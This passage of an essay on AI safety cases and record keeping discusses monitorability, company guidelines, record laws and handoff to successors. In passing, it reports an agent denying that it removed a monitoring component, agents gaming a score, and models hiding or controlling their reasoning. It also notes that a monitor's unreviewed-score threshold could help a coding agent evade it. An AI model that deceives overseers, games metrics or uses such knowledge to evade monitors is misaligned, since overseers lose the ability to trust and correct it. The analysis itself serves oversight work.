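A safety case can go out of date even if the system doesn't change. Vincent Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for this ability did not exist yet. A safety case that relied on reading the model's reasoning would have needed review when the test appeared.

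An assumption can also weaken gradually from one model to the next. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two rough indicators of how well people can monitor a model through its reasoning: how much the model can work out without writing anything down, and how well it can control what it writes. Better base models could work out more without written reasoning, and some kinds of further training gave models more control over what they wrote. The researchers expect that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, so it should test monitorability again with each new model.

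OpenAI published early guidelines for such documents on 28 September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results). It describes full safety cases as a goal, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

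A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, summarizes what the guidelines ask teams to do. Several points would help a successor:

- The company stores transcripts of agents in training, evaluation and internal use so that nobody can alter them. This could settle cases like that of the agent that denied removing a monitoring component.
- A second team member writes a dissent that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team has to answer it.
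- Senior leaders review the case, and each of them can veto the run.
- If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company has a plan ready for pausing every affected run.

Another Chinese report, *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026), adds that teams should be able to trace every later use of a model that turns out to be misaligned. Otherwise, a successor might fix the model but overlook the training data that model had already produced for others.

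The written dissent also responds to an objection to safety cases. Feakins and colleagues cite Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. This worry is reasonable because someone who has to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. A successor who inherits only the winning argument would be even less likely to look. The dissent and the team's answers let the successor see which doubts remained.

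OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them, so they are evidence of what it intended, not yet of what its records contain. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a subsection on the key assumptions behind its assessment of whether people could lose control of the model. Such a list is a good start, but each assumption also needs someone responsible for it and a stated condition for rechecking it. In 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* described when and how to update a safety case as an open research question, and the later guidelines only partly answer it.

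### Agents that share research notes

AI agents now do some alignment research and leave records for each other. In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which nine Claude agents spent five days working on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and kept their code in a shared store. Two human researchers had spent a week on existing methods and closed 23% of the performance gap between training on the weak judgements and training on correct answers. The agents closed 97% after about 800 hours of combined work.

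The best method did not significantly improve a production model when Anthropic tried it, and some agents found ways to score well without solving the problem. A successor who read only the forum's highest scores could therefore choose a method that does not work outside the experiment. The agents also mostly worked in parallel, so the result is little evidence of how well a fresh agent could take over months later. Nor do the figures show how much the shared notes contributed and how much came from having nine capable agents.

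OpenAI describes using AI judges to look for misaligned behaviour in millions of conversations. For each problem, the judge explains what went wrong, quotes the evidence and describes the apparent effect on the user. Conversations in which the user's mood got worse were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. The judges do not continue each other's work from notes, but a successor can check each diagnosis against the quoted passage.

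### What the law requires

Laws on AI records mainly serve authorities, auditors and the public. The EU AI Act has the most detailed rules, and its strictest ones cover *high-risk* systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan.

Articles 12 and 19 of the Act require these systems to log events automatically, and the provider must keep the logs for at least six months. Companies that use the systems have the same duty for logs under their control. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. The provider must also write technical documentation, keep it up to date, and keep it available to authorities for 10 years after the system goes on the market. It must cover the main design choices and the reasons and assumptions behind them, changes over the system's life, and dated, signed test reports.

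These duties were to apply from August 2026, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

Separate rules in the Act have applied to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. Their developers must keep documentation of training, testing and evaluation results up to date and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. A voluntary code of practice adds detail to these rules. Developers that sign it keep documentation for 10 years after a model's release and, for the most capable models, send the AI Office a report on the model's risks. They must update the report if their grounds for considering those risks acceptable have become much weaker, and in most cases at least every six months. Each update includes a changelog of what changed and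 why. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) cites the code and also has separate headings for updating these reports and for record keeping.

This update rule comes closer than anything else in the European rules to requiring a maintained safety case.

In the United States, three states have passed laws for the largest developers:

- California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They also publish a report with each new model, send the state summaries of their risk assessments for internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They may black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish, but must keep the full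 text of those passages for five years.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. The legislature's original version would have made developers keep test records for as long as they deployed a model plus five years, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The amended act largely follows California's, apparently including the five-year rule for blacked-out passages.
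- Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and requires annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor will want evidence that the developer followed its own framework, so the law gives developers a strong reason to keep records beyond the ones they publish.

The original New York rule would have helped successors more than anything in the California law, because they could have repeated the tests instead of having to trust the results.

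Companies turn such rules into their own documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit California's law and the EU code. Its risk assessment covers models that OpenAI has released. It also covers some models in internal use, but only for the risk that they get around oversight. But much long-running safety work happens before release, or on tools like the monitor that are never released.

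### Could a successor continue from the legal file?

The monitoring team probably owes none of these records, since its company only uses coding agents on its own software. But suppose the EU's rules for high-risk systems applied to the monitor, and the team kept exactly what they require. The engineer who takes over would find some parts of the record in good order and others missing:

| What the successor needs | What the legal file would contain |
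|---|---|
| Current state | The threshold of 55 and a description of the monitor, but probably no list of unfinished work |
| Reasons | The rationale for 55. The rejected threshold of 60 might appear as a trade-off, or not at all. |
| Restrictions | General arrangements for human oversight. The evaluation lead's ruling could easily be missing. |
| Evidence | Signed test reports, including the result for the 200 harmless transcripts |
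| Taking over | Nothing |

The file is best on evidence and fairly good on reasons, where it requires more than many teams record voluntarily. It is weakest on half-finished evaluations, because it describes a finished product that is on the market. An authority can ask the provider about anything unclear and never has to run the remaining transcripts itself.

Different retention periods can also leave a decision record without the logs it cites. The team may keep record 14 for 10 years but delete the logs of the March leak after six months. A successor who arrives in October could read that the monitor scored the transcript 62, but could no longer open the transcript or run a new version of the monitor on it. While a decision is in force, a team should therefore keep any log that the decision record cites, unless it has a good reason to delete the log.

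California's framework would help even less with daily work, because it describes how a company manages catastrophic risks in general. It could still help successors understand why a company changed its policy, since the law requires the company to publish a justification.

A company can satisfy these laws and still leave its successors poorly informed, but some of the same records serve both purposes, which saves work. The team can take the test reports and the reasons for design choices straight from its own records. It would only have to add a handoff note that lists the open tasks and explains what is blocking the work.

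### Reasons to record less

**Secrecy.** In the discussion of Meta's logbook, nharada called it the "true secret sauce" because it contained the practical tricks that research papers leave out. Such tricks make a log valuable to competitors as well as successors, which is a good reason not to publish it but a weak reason not to write it. California's redaction rule shows one way to keep a full record without disclosing all of it, since the public sees a version with passages blacked out while the company keeps the original.

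Safety records could also help a coding agent that wanted to avoid the monitor. Record 14 shows that nobody reviews transcripts with scores below 55, and the evaluation files show which leaks score low. The monitoring team should store these files where its own agents can read them but the monitored agents cannot. If the same model does both jobs, the team has to rely on access rights for each session.

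**Legal exposure.** In American lawsuits, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. A written dissent that predicted an accident could be very damaging in court, so lawyers may advise staff to raise doubts by phone. The company then has no record of the warnings its successors most need. This advice also carries legal risk. A company with no record of its precautions will find it hard to show that it took any, and it can be penalized for destroying documents once a lawsuit is likely. I think this pressure is more likely to make records vague than to eliminate them, and vague records are harder for a successor to recognize as incomplete.

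**Privacy.** Transcripts can contain passwords, personal messages and medical details, and European data protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. OpenAI's plan to store transcripts so that nobody can alter them could conflict with a person's right to have data deleted. Privacy is the strongest reason to record less, but it applies mainly to raw transcripts, because decision records rarely need personal data. The monitoring team could replace the leaked password in the March transcript with an invented one of the same form. It should then run the monitor on the new version and save that score too, since the change might affect it.

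**Cost.** Few public figures exist on the cost of keeping safety records. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. That figure covers analysing what agents do, and storing the text should cost far less. For written records, staff time is probably the larger cost. A dissent, for example, takes one person's time to write and the training team's time to answer. A laboratory can justify that time for a frontier training run, but the monitoring team would do better to record a change to the nightly job in two lines of the commit message.
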